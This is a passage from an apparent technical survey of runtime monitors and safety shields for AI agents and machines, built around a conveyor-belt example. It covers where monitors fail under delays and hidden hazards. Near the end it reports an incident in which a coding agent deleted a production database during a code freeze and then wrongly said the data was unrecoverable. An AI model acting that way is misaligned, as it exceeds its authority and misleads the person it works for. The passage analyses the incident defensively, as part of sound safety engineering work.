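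Furia and Rossi's assumption also excludes propositions that are true only for an instant, such as `start`. The software that sends the `start` command should therefore write a timestamped entry into the trace, so that the monitor doesn't have to detect the command by sampling.

Even when the assumption holds, sampling makes time limits less precise. R4 requires the belt to stop within one second of the gate opening. If a monitor reads both every 0.1 seconds and R4 holds on the samples, the monitor can guarantee only that the belt stopped within 1.1 seconds. Checking the samples against a limit of 0.9 seconds guarantees the one-second limit. In general, Furia and Rossi widen the time window of an "eventually" requirement by one sampling period at each end and shrink the window of an "always" requirement by the same amount.

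Their proof covers formulas without nested temporal operators. R4 qualifies because they read every formula as a claim about all moments, which makes the outer G unnecessary.

### Acting on an outdated observation

A condition may change between the time a program checks it and the time the program acts on it. Security researchers call this gap *time of check to time of use*. It often lasts a fraction of a second in ordinary programs, but with an agent it includes the time the language model needs to choose its next action.

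Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the problem in agents built on language models. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo and looked for cases where one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. They found this pattern in 56 of the tasks. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
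|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53 |
| Automaton monitor | Stops the agent before the second call of a risky pair | Detected 14% of the agent's risky sequences |
| Fused tools | Runs the check and the action as one operation | Average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

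The automaton did poorly because GPT-4o had labelled the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions alone. Whether a later call relies on an earlier one also depends on the user's request, so a monitor can track the order of calls perfectly and still fail to identify which order matters.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% probably includes only the cases that the automaton detected, since hand labelling found a gap in 55 of the 66 plans. The shorter gap between check and action is a more useful result than the drop in vulnerable runs. But a fused tool acts before the model can process the result of the check, so it suits only decisions that ordinary code can make, such as "book this slot if it is still free".

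In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the delay between a web-browsing agent reading a page and acting on it within a single step. They ran ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, where the layout shifted, a price changed or a code expired while the agent was deciding. All ten agents sometimes acted on outdated information. Agents that identify a button by its name in the page's code handled layout shifts better than agents that click on screen coordinates, but they still bought a ticket after its price had risen above the user's limit.

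Their defence asks the browser to report every relevant change from the moment the agent observes the page. Immediately before the action, the software looks at the list of changes. If the list is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user. In the notation used so far, this is

```
G(act → ((not page_changed) S page_observed))
```

which has the same form as R2, with the observation in place of the button press and a change to the page in place of the open gate.

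Jiang and colleagues added the defence to one of the agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without it, the agent acted on outdated information in all 14 cases. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference, but the defence prevented the error in every run and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. About 0.13 seconds still pass between the final check and the click, compared with about 10 seconds of planning before.

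The test measured only whether the outdated action went ahead, not whether the agent finished its task or how often the defence stopped harmless actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving elements can cause unnecessary alerts. If relevant changes arrive at random, once every 30 seconds on average, at least one will occur during about 28% of ten-second decisions. If they arrive every five seconds on average, that share rises to about 86%, and an agent that starts again after each cancellation will need, on average, seven or eight attempts to make a single click.

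In July 2026, the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* counted only these two papers on the problem. Several more have appeared since.

### Choosing what to check again

A planned action can still be right after the page changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) takes an agent's finished proposal, changes the surrounding data in ways that do or don't matter to it, and compares checks that the agent's software could run just before the action takes effect. The strictest check blocks the action if anything has changed. A narrower one blocks it only if something the agent read has changed, and a third retests whether the required condition holds.

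For the conveyor, suppose the agent has read the gate switch and the latest scan and decided to start the belt. The last two columns both recheck a condition, one using only the present state and the other using R2.

| What happens while the agent decides | Any change blocks | A change in what it read blocks | Gate closed and scan clear now | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp goes on in another hall | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
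| A new scan also finds nobody | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The gate opens and stays open | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The gate opens and closes again | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The first two rows are harmless, so blocking them is a false alarm. The last row is the situation from run B, where testing the present condition again permits the start. R2 gives the right answer in all four rows, so the temporal formula is more useful here than checking the sensors again.

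Simpler checks still help when nobody has written down the condition. *Atomix* (2026), which controls an agent's tool calls, stores the version number of each piece of data the agent reads. If a number has gone up by the time the agent tries to commit its changes, Atomix cancels them and tries again with the new data. *Cordon* (2026) holds back outside effects, such as a message or a payment, until it has checked the whole set of changes against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. The delay matters because software can't recall a sent payment the way it can undo a local file change.

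Something can still change after a check, however late the check comes. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore requires that a successful check stay protected until the action has used it. Databases can do this by testing a condition and writing the result in one indivisible operation. The conveyor's equivalent is a lock on the gate. The controller has to lock the gate, then check that the cell is empty, then start the belt. If it checks before locking, somebody can enter the cell between the two steps.

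### What happens when the world doesn't wait: RT-SAFE

In a web browser, the danger usually comes from an outdated action. In a street or a factory, an agent can also cause or suffer harm while it is still choosing an action. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by having agents walk through a simulated city, comparing runs in which the simulator paused while the model was thinking with runs in which pedestrians and vehicles kept moving.

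The test covered 36 routes on five city maps and used eight models that can interpret images. At each step, the agent received a camera image, frames from its previous action, and text describing its position, its next waypoint and the traffic rules. It then chose one of 16 actions: a move of up to four metres, a turn, or a wait of one to three seconds. The simulator recorded collisions, contact with hazards such as oil on the ground, and traffic violations. The comparison used the most crowded version of each route, which gave 288 runs per condition.

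| | World paused while the model thinks | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while thinking | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The 0.7% is two runs out of 288. The agents did slightly better in the moving world if arrival is the only measure.

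About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was thinking. Collisions during actions also roughly doubled, partly because agents took more steps. But the rate of these collisions per decision also rose, from 0.07 to 0.11, as expected if the images were outdated. The collisions in the paused world show the third gap, because pedestrians there also moved while the agent carried out its action. Some of those collisions simply resulted from bad choices, and the figures don't separate them from collisions caused by the gap.

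The next table compares the models. The thinking time is the average response time multiplied by the average number of decisions.

| Model | Collisions, paused | Collisions, moving | Seconds per response | Minutes of thinking per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.3 | 18.9 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 5.2 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.8 | 33.0 | 12.6 | 15 |
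| Inkling | 1.2 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.0 | 71.0 | 42.8 | 41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2.7 | 78.4 | 38.2 | 43 |

Inkling made the safest choices in the paused world but came fifth in the moving one. All eight models had about 1.5 to 3 collisions per minute of thinking, so they differed in the number of these collisions largely because some left the agent standing in the street longer. Xu and colleagues found that, across all three levels of crowding, thinking time per run accounts for 93% of the variation in the models' average collision counts. Eight models are too few to prove that thinking time is the cause, but the paused runs strongly suggest that it is.

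Some details make the results look worse than they are. A single long contact can count as several collisions, which probably inflates the figure for the moving world more, since long pauses leave more time for repeated counts. Agents in the moving world also touched oil, water or a tripping hazard an average of 1.79 times per run, so most runs would have failed the strict safety test even without a collision. Only the prompt for the moving world included advice to prefer shorter, safer actions. The agents did take shorter moves, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the moving world and that advice.

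### More thinking, more collisions

Xu and colleagues then raised the models' reasoning effort from the default to a higher setting. Collisions in the moving world rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. In an extreme example, Claude Fable 5.1's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds at its highest setting, and its collisions rose from 18.9 to 64.9 per run, although fewer of them happened during its actions.

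GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. Its collisions fell from 36.8 to 31.5, almost entirely because collisions during its actions fell from 7.5 to 2.5. It spent longer on each decision but made fewer decisions, so its total thinking time changed little and its collisions during thinking stayed at about 29.

A safeguard that runs only when the agent proposes an action can't prevent collisions that happen while the agent is thinking, because there is no proposal to check yet. Even if it took no time and prevented every collision during an action, 34.31 of the 40.68 collisions would remain. A slow safeguard could increase the total. If a second model spent five seconds checking each of the roughly 60 decisions in a run, the agent would stand in the street for five more minutes. At 1.5 to 3 collisions a minute, that would add 7 to 15 collisions, while the check could prevent at most 6.

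These are estimates based on collision counts from Xu and colleagues, who didn't test any monitors or shields. A shield could also help indirectly by treating thinking as an action with a known duration and forbidding moves that would leave the agent on a busy crossing while it plans the next one.

To handle a pedestrian who approaches while the model is thinking, a safeguard has to run on its own schedule and be able to act without the model. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes such a safeguard, NightWatch, for agents that operate computers. NightWatch uses a small vision model to examine every frame of the screen, and it can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel an action the main model has already chosen. A similar safeguard for a robot would also need a simple action of its own, such as stepping aside.

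*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes agents that miss an event, such as a notification that disappears before they look, from agents that act on an outdated decision. Continuous observation prevents missed events, but an agent can still act on an outdated decision if new information can influence only its next one. To prevent that, the software also has to update or cancel the decision in progress.

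Training can reduce the problem too. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the moving city with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision. On new maps with fewer pedestrians, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, down from 17.8 before training. It also covered 2.9 metres per decision instead of 0.6, so it spent far less time thinking over the same distance. The test had only 16 routes, each run twice.

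### Shields for delayed observations

The shields in the previous section were designed for cases where the current state is known. In practice, a camera image takes time to travel through the system, so the shield has to act before it receives an observation of the current state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) extends the safety game to cover this delay.

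Suppose the delay is at most k steps. The shield has the state from k steps ago and a record of every action the agent has taken since, but not how the environment responded. It can use these to compute every state the world could be in now, and it permits an action only if the action is safe in all of them. For example, if a pedestrian can move one metre per half-second step and the observation is three steps old, the shield must account for every position within three metres of the pedestrian's last known position.

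To compute the shield, a program first solves the game without delay, then adds one step of delay at a time. If the agent can't stay safe from a state with a short delay, it can't with a longer one either, so the program discards that state before continuing. This keeps the calculation manageable, although in the worst case the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in a driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driver. In the tested encounters, the car never collided with another car and never violated the safety rule with pedestrians. The shield braked earlier when delays were longer. In the pedestrian scenario, the program took 0.8 seconds to compute a shield assuming no delay and 119 seconds assuming a delay of three steps. The program computes the shield before the car drives off, so this doesn't slow the car's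 reactions.

A second test shows that the shield reduces performance. In this test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to keep them from colliding.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions per 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected over a third fewer treasures. The shield intervened more often because it lacked the information to rule out the worst possible position for the child. Many of the extra interventions proved unnecessary because the child was elsewhere.

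A delay can also keep a machine from running at all. In the conveyor game, a belt that stops within one second can run even with an unlocked gate, because the shield can stop it when somebody appears at the gate. If the shield's observations arrive one second late, a person may already be at the gate when the latest observation still shows an empty cell, and they may reach the belt one second later. The shield can't rule this out at any step, so it never lets the belt start.

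Late messages cause the same difficulty for a monitor. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) explains that any number of events may have occurred within the longest possible delay without reaching the monitor. If the gate's messages can take 0.3 seconds to arrive, the monitor can never confirm that R2 holds at the present moment. After waiting 0.3 seconds, it can determine whether R2 held when the wait began, but not whether R2 holds now.

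An agent's computing time doesn't count towards the delay in these shields if they check the finished proposal against the latest sensor data. Only the age of that data matters. A language model that takes ten seconds to respond may propose many unsuitable actions, but the shield can still evaluate them correctly.

### A time budget for the conveyor

For a running belt, the different delays add up to a simple condition. Somebody opens the gate and walks to the belt, and the belt has to stand still before they arrive. In the worst case the gate opens just after a reading, so the system loses a full sampling period before the next one. The reading then has to reach the controller, the controller has to decide, and the belt has to stop:

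```
sampling period + transmission + decision + stopping < walking time
```

The sum of the first two terms is the maximum age of the data. Suppose the walk takes one second and the engineer has fitted a brake that stops the belt in 0.4 seconds. These and the other figures are invented but plausible.

| | Language model decides | Monitor decides | Hard-wired switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | None |
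| Transmission | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | None |
| Decision | 10.00 s | 0.01 s | 0.03 s |
| Stopping | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| **Total** | **10.55 s** | **0.56 s** | **0.43 s** |

The monitor and the switch both stop the belt in time. The language model would do so only if the gate were more than ten seconds' walk from the belt. The original belt takes two seconds to stop, so all three are too slow for it, and a faster monitor wouldn't help.

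The condition also gives the longest acceptable sampling period. With a monitor, this is 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.40 = 0.54 seconds. Detecting a hazard at all allows a much longer period. If somebody reaches into the cell for two seconds, a sensor that takes a reading every two seconds is certain to detect them, but only 27% of the time will it do so early enough to stop the belt.

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) shows how to prove such properties automatically for vehicles. The method requires a sampling interval short enough that the monitor can't miss a dangerous state, and a backup controller that restores safety within a fixed time. In one example, a car keeps enough distance from the car ahead to stay safe even if its monitor misjudges the situation twice in a row. For the conveyor, each wrong reading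 takes another 0.1 seconds, and the monitor's total of 0.56 seconds allows four wrong readings in a row.

The budget also shows a weakness in R3, which accepts a clear scan up to five seconds old. A person who enters just after that scan can be at the belt four seconds before it starts. The age limit should be shorter than the walking time, and the scan should still be within that limit when the belt moves, not just when the agent proposes the start. If the language model writes its command ten seconds after reading the scan, the controller needs a new scan before carrying out the command.

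Whether the monitor is fast enough depends on the walking time, which the engineer has to estimate for the fastest person who might come through the gate. If someone in a hurry reaches the belt in half a second, the monitor is 0.06 seconds too slow, and only the hard-wired switch stops the belt in time.

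## Hazards the monitor cannot observe

The monitor cannot observe the worker kneeling behind the conveyor motor, so faster sensing doesn't help. An engineer's options depend on why the monitor misses the danger.

| Why the monitor misses the danger | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only earlier readings show it | The gate has opened since somebody last cleared the cell | Store the relevant history, as R2 does |
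| The readings would be the same without it | After the gate opened, a worker may or may not be behind the motor | Add a sensor or send somebody to look, and block the start until then |
| Nobody wrote a proposition for it | Solvent vapour from a leaking drum could catch fire when the motor starts | Somebody has to notice the danger and add it to the rules |

Storing more history doesn't reveal whether the worker is behind the motor, because the history is the same either way. A gas detector can log vapour readings, but they don't affect the monitor's verdicts unless a rule uses them.

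### Keeping track of every possible state

When the readings leave several states possible, a shield can keep a list of them all. This list is the *belief support*. A belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states, and its support contains every state with a probability above zero. If B is the current belief support, the agent takes action a and then receives observation z, the new belief support is:

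```
B' = { s' : a can lead from some state s in B to s',
            and z is possible in s' }
```

In other words, the shield lists everything that could have happened next and deletes whatever the observation rules out.

Suppose the conveyor's scanner covers the whole cell except the space behind the motor. The gate now has a lock that keeps it shut while the belt runs, because otherwise the shield would never let the belt start.

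| Time | Event | Possible states of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Worker confirms that the cell is empty | Empty |
| 14 s | Gate closes after four seconds, with no scan in between | Empty, person in view, person behind the motor |
| 15 s | Scan finds nobody | Empty, person behind the motor |
| 20 s | Another scan finds nobody, and the agent proposes `start` | Empty, person behind the motor |
| 30 s | The scanner and a second one aimed behind the motor both find nobody | Empty |

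At 20 seconds, the shield blocks the belt from starting because a start would be safe in one of the two possible states and dangerous in the other. At 30 seconds, the shield permits a start. The two scanners must scan at the same moment. Otherwise, the worker could move from behind the motor into view between the two scans, and neither scanner would detect the worker.

R2 also blocks the start at 20 seconds. Its stored value is a handmade summary of the belief support and becomes true again only when somebody presses the button. Any evidence that rules out a person, including the double scan, can update the belief support itself, but the engineer has to supply a model of how people can move.

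The belief support also does not include how likely each state is. If somebody stays behind the motor after one in 10,000 gate openings, the shield still blocks the motor from starting after every opening.

### What these shields achieved

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested such shields in six simulated grid worlds. The agents learned by trial and error with only partial information. In one world, the agent had to cross a maze of traps but could not observe its own position. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes had a safety violation, averaged over the six worlds.

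| Shield | While learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly during training | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out during training | 27 | 5 |

Agents that received the belief support but had no shield still made unsafe choices. The belief support describes what may be true now, but not what an action could lead to. It can still help an agent learn when an action is safe. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is usually safe but not during a gas leak. An agent can learn the difference more easily if its input distinguishes the two situations.

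The zeros in the second row follow from a proof, which requires a model of the possible moves but not their probabilities. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include moves that never happen, but it must include every move that can. An engineer can therefore safely include a person climbing the fence in the model, though the monitor will then block more starts.

Blocking actions with a shield often helped the agents. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. The shield helped much less in a world called Evade, where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. There, the shield blocked moves with a tiny risk of collision, which agents without a shield usually made without colliding. Carr and colleagues note that such blocking could even reduce performance.

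A shield that only forbids bad states can also eventually block every action, so Carr and colleagues used shields that keep the agent's goal reachable. If the conveyor had only one scanner and no button, opening the gate once would make it permanently impossible to rule out a person behind the motor. A shield that had to keep the belt usable would therefore never unlock the gate.

The computation grows quickly because n states have 2^n − 1 possible belief supports, more than a million for n = 20. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the world into regions and compute a smaller shield for each. An action goes ahead only if all the smaller shields permit it.

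| World | States | Time for a single shield | Time for divided shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Larger maze | 401 | None after 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept (catching a robot before it escapes) | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Larger Intercept | 49,235 | None after 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Where the paper gives the full number of states, the largest solvable version of a world grew at most about fivefold, although the paper claims that the method handles worlds about 100 times larger than before.

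The single shield for the small maze took four times as long to compute as the one for Evade, which has 40 times as many states. This is probably because almost all positions in the maze look the same to the agent, so many more belief supports are possible. An extra sensor on the conveyor could therefore make the shield faster to compute as well as less restrictive.

Dividing the shield slowed learning somewhat. During training, agents with divided shields succeeded in 75% of runs and those with a single shield succeeded in 90%, but both groups reached 95% after training. Neither group violated a safety rule.

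### Verdicts about events that no sensor reports

A monitor can also use a model of how the world behaves. In *assumption-based monitoring*, it considers only runs that fit both the observations and the model. It reports "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided" as before. If no run fits, the model must be wrong, and the monitor reports a fourth verdict, "out-of-model".

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses a *timed automaton* as the model. A timed automaton has clocks that control when it can move between states. In a conveyor version of one of the paper's abstract examples, each press of the clearance button locks the gate for ten minutes, and the monitor receives the button presses but no gate readings. The rule is that nobody enters during the first 20 minutes.

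| Button press | Gate locked until at least |
|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 10 |
| Between minutes 6 and 7 | Minute 16 |
| Between minutes 15 and 16 | Minute 25 |

By minute 16, the monitor can report that the rule is satisfied, even though four of the 20 minutes remain and it has no sensor to detect people entering.

Now suppose the bolt is broken and a worker walks in at minute 12. The button presses are the same, so the monitor still reports "satisfied", and an agent that relies on this verdict may start the belt with the worker inside. The monitor can detect a false assumption only if some observation contradicts it. If it also received readings from a gate switch, the gate opening at minute 12 would contradict the model, and the monitor would report "out-of-model".

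Cimatti and colleagues prove that a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict can later change only to "out-of-model". A controller should stop the belt when that happens, but the new verdict may come too late. They also prove that a stricter assumption never makes a verdict less definite. This makes it tempting to assume more than anybody has checked, because the monitor then reaches more verdicts even if the assumption is false.

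One test used a simulated conveyor belt. A healthy machine took 8 to 10 time units to process an item, and a faulty one took 7 to 9. The monitor received start, stop and movement signals with imprecise times, but no fault signal. It could still infer a fault by combining several signals. Suppose the first item starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10. At that point, the machine could be either healthy or faulty. In the model, a healthy machine could start the second item no earlier than 11 and finish it no earlier than 19. If the second stop comes between 16 and 18, the machine must be faulty.

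Cimatti and colleagues ran this test 1,000 times with a faulty machine. In 93 runs, the monitor detected the fault after two signals, and the slowest detection took 77. The simulated signals always followed the model, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. If a mechanic fitted a faster tool and a healthy machine finished in 7.5 units, the monitor would report a fault. If the machine finished in 6.5 units, the monitor would report "out-of-model", because even a faulty machine takes at least 7.

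A model can also let a monitor reach verdicts earlier. In another test, ten events followed one another at intervals of 50 to 100 time units, and the last had to come within 675 units of the first. With the interval limits in its model, the monitor reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 runs, compared with 33 without them.

Hidden events added little computing time. With up to 20 in a row, the monitor took 25 microseconds per observation on average. With a large model of 14,336 states, it took up to 1.3 seconds, which is too slow for stopping the belt.

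### Calculating with unknown values

The symbolic monitor by Kallwies and colleagues can sometimes reach a verdict even when a value is missing. In one example, the sum of a computer's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor updates the sum by adding the newest reading and subtracting the one that has dropped out. When it adds the 7, the missing reading cancels out and the sum is 16, which exceeds the limit.

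| Method | Sum after three readings | Sum after four readings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 10 to 14 | 12 to 20 | Undecided |
| Symbols | x + 9 | x + 9 + 7 − x = 16 | Violated |

When the monitor both adds and subtracts a missing reading, the method with ranges allows the reading to have a different value each time. The symbol x stands for the same value both times, so it cancels out.

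Kallwies and colleagues also tested the method on a recording of 14 heartbeats. When a burst of readings was missing, the monitor with ranges lost track and never recovered, while the symbolic monitor's output was uncertain only around the gap. They added the assumption that heartbeats are at least about half a second apart, which let the symbolic monitor detect a beat immediately after a gap. In a person with an irregular heartbeat, this assumption could make the monitor miss a heartbeat.

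In a second test, on car emissions, neither method could determine whether a test drive was valid when readings were missing completely. With the added assumption that speed and altitude change little between readings, the symbolic monitor reached the right verdict with up to 4% of readings missing. It took 25 milliseconds per reading in this test and 97 milliseconds in the heartbeat test.

### When a hidden event can be detected at all

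An engineer can find out before installing a monitor whether the planned sensors are sufficient. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* call a hidden event *diagnosable* within D steps if an observer can always be certain, D steps after the event, that it has happened. In the notation used so far:

```
G(entered → X^D K(O entered))
```

X^D means "D steps later", and K means "true in every possible run that fits the observations". The condition fails exactly when the event happens in one possible run but not in another, and both runs produce the same observations until D steps after the event. A program can search for such a pair of runs in time polynomial in the size of the model.

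The lecture notes illustrate this with four abstract systems, which correspond to different sensors in the conveyor cell:

| What the sensors report after an unseen entry | When an observer can be certain |
|---|---|
| An alarm comes two steps later | After two steps |
| Nothing unusual | Never |
| A signal that normally arrives at every step is missing once | Immediately |
| An alarm comes eventually, after any length of time | Eventually, but with no time limit |

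The third system shows that a missing signal can also be evidence. The fourth system does not help with the conveyor if a person can reach the belt in one second.

A monitor can detect every such event within D steps without ever raising a false alarm only if the event is diagnosable within D steps. With a single scanner, the worker behind the motor is not diagnosable, so no monitor can meet both requirements. R2 handles the hidden worker by allowing false alarms.

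### When another agent has the missing information

Suppose the conveyor cell has two gates, and a different software agent watches each one. Each agent detects anyone who enters through its own gate, but neither can tell on its own that the cell is empty, because somebody may have used the other gate.

If a single observer can detect within D steps that an event has happened, it can also confirm within D steps that the event has not happened, and vice versa. *Runtime Verification* shows that this no longer holds with several observers. In one of its examples, some agent can always detect a fault one step after it happens, but no agent can confirm that there hasn't been one. The conveyor agent needs this kind of confirmation, because it must establish that nobody is inside before it starts the belt.

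Suppose one agent logs an entry at 50 seconds, a second agent starts the belt at 51 seconds, and the log entry reaches the second agent at 53 seconds. A monitor that reads the combined log afterwards will correctly report a violation, but the second agent could not have detected it in time. An agent that wants to start the belt therefore has to ask the other agent first and wait for the answer.

An agent's *causal past* at a given moment is the set of events whose effects could have reached it by then. The agent can enforce a rule only if the rule depends solely on those events. For example, a rule could keep the belt off until a message arrives from the other agent confirming that its gate is locked and that nobody has come through since the last clearance.

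### Checking what the agent believes

A monitor can also check whether an agent has enough evidence for what it believes. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace true and false with an *opinion* that has three parts: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a proposition and s against it, a common version is:

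```
belief      = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief   = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
```

For the proposition that the conveyor cell is empty, this gives:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scans | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 scans find nobody | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 98 scans find nobody | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 49 scans find nobody, 49 find somebody | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

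If the cell is empty half of the time, the first and last rows both give a 50% probability that it is empty now, so a single probability would not show whether there is no evidence or plenty of conflicting evidence.

Rules in this logic describe how opinions may develop over time. For example, a rule can say that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it must eventually believe that it is stopping. The monitor combines the opinions from successive moments and reports a verdict when the result crosses a threshold the engineer chose. The logic has no "since" or "until", so an engineer can't write R2 in it directly.

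The engineer also chooses how to combine the opinions. One method treats every scan as independent evidence, so 98 scans by the same scanner would give a belief of 0.98 that the cell is empty, even with a worker in the scanner's blind spot. Averaging the opinions avoids this false confidence, because repeating a scan then adds nothing. But the engineer should still use a separate proposition for the space behind the motor. If no scan covers that space, the proposition's uncertainty stays at 1, and a rule that requires an uncertainty below 0.1 for every part of the cell will block the start.

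Herd and colleagues illustrate the method on a simple example. Such a monitor can catch an agent that acts on too little evidence, but not one that acts on plenty of misleading evidence.

### Rules that require a look

Blocking an action is more useful if the agent can then do something to resolve the uncertainty. In Evade, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point in the 2022 experiments by Carr and colleagues, the shield blocked two directions because the robot might be there. The agent then scanned, which reduced the number of places where the robot could be. The scan used up a move, which matters when the robot is faster than the agent.

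A shield of this kind permits a scan but doesn't require one, so an agent may simply wait or keep proposing the blocked action. An error message could tell it which observation is missing. An engineer can also write the requirement as a rule:

```
G(start → (gate_closed S full_scan_clear))
```

`full_scan_clear` is true when the gate is closed and both scanners detect nobody at the same moment. The rule is like R2, but requires the double scan instead of the button. R3 also requires a scan, but accepts one with a blind spot.

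The rule has to depend on what the scan found, not just on whether the agent ran it. If the rule required only a call to `scan`, a language model could get the result "person behind the motor" and start the belt anyway. The same applies to a software agent that has to list a folder's contents before deleting it. The listing shows that the information was available, but not that the agent used it.

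### Dangers that nobody modelled

All these checks can pass while there is solvent vapour in the cell. The gate is locked, both scanners detect nobody, and "empty" is the only state in the belief support. The proofs behind the monitor and the shield are still correct, but they cover only the written rules, and no rule mentions vapour.

Sometimes an unmodelled danger produces an observation that contradicts the model. Suppose the model allows people to enter only through the gate, but somebody climbs the fence and the scanner detects them. If the gate has stayed closed since the last clearance, no state fits this observation and the updated belief support is empty, which is equivalent to the verdict "out-of-model". If the climber hides behind the motor before the next scan, no observation contradicts the model. The vapour doesn't produce a contradiction either, because it affects neither the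 scanners nor the gate switch.

An engineer can guard against some unanticipated hazards by permitting a start only when every available reading is within its normal range, including readings that no specific rule uses. A gas detector could then block the start even though nobody had thought of solvent. But if the cell has 50 independent readings and each is outside its normal range 1% of the time for harmless reasons, this rule will block about 40% of safe starts.

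A vision model might detect a drum lying on its side, but it can't detect vapour. Some precautions work without identifying the danger. Good ventilation disperses many kinds of vapour, and a motor that can't produce sparks won't ignite them. If a worker smells the solvent and reports it, the engineer can add the proposition `vapour_present`, but then has to find a sensor that can detect the vapour.

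## Monitoring, prediction and shielding compared on the same cases

Engineers often discover a missing rule only after something has gone wrong. This section compares monitoring, prediction and shielding on real incidents involving a coding agent and Waymo's driverless cars, and on two constructed cases. Nobody has replayed the incidents through a monitor, a predictor or a shield, so any account of what one of them would have done is analysis rather than a test result.

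The comparison assumes that software holds each command until the monitor has checked it. The monitor can then block an action that would break a rule immediately. A shield also blocks an action that could make a later violation unavoidable.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live production database of a project run by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. He described the deletion in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

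The same command would have been acceptable before the freeze, or on a test copy. A rule therefore needs to know which database d the command affects and whether a freeze is in force:

```
frozen = (not freeze_lifted) S freeze_declared
G((write(d) and production(d)) → not frozen)
```

A monitor with this rule would have blocked the deletion, and it would have had time to, since a database command can wait a few milliseconds. But something first has to turn the user's instruction into `freeze_declared`. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent probably had the instruction only as text in its conversation. A "freeze" button that sets a flag would have worked as well as the formula.

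A predictor is a poor fit here. ProbGuard needs recordings of earlier runs of the same task, which a one-off project doesn't have. TRAC could have sampled the agent's next steps and might have found the deletion, but its reminder would have repeated an instruction the agent was already ignoring. A shield would have refused the command, like the monitor. It could also have required a tested backup before any deletion, which would protect the data even when no freeze is in force.

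Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This works like a physical interlock, because an agent without the production password can't delete the live data, whatever it has misunderstood. But someone else then has to make every approved change to the live database.

### Driving past a stopped school bus

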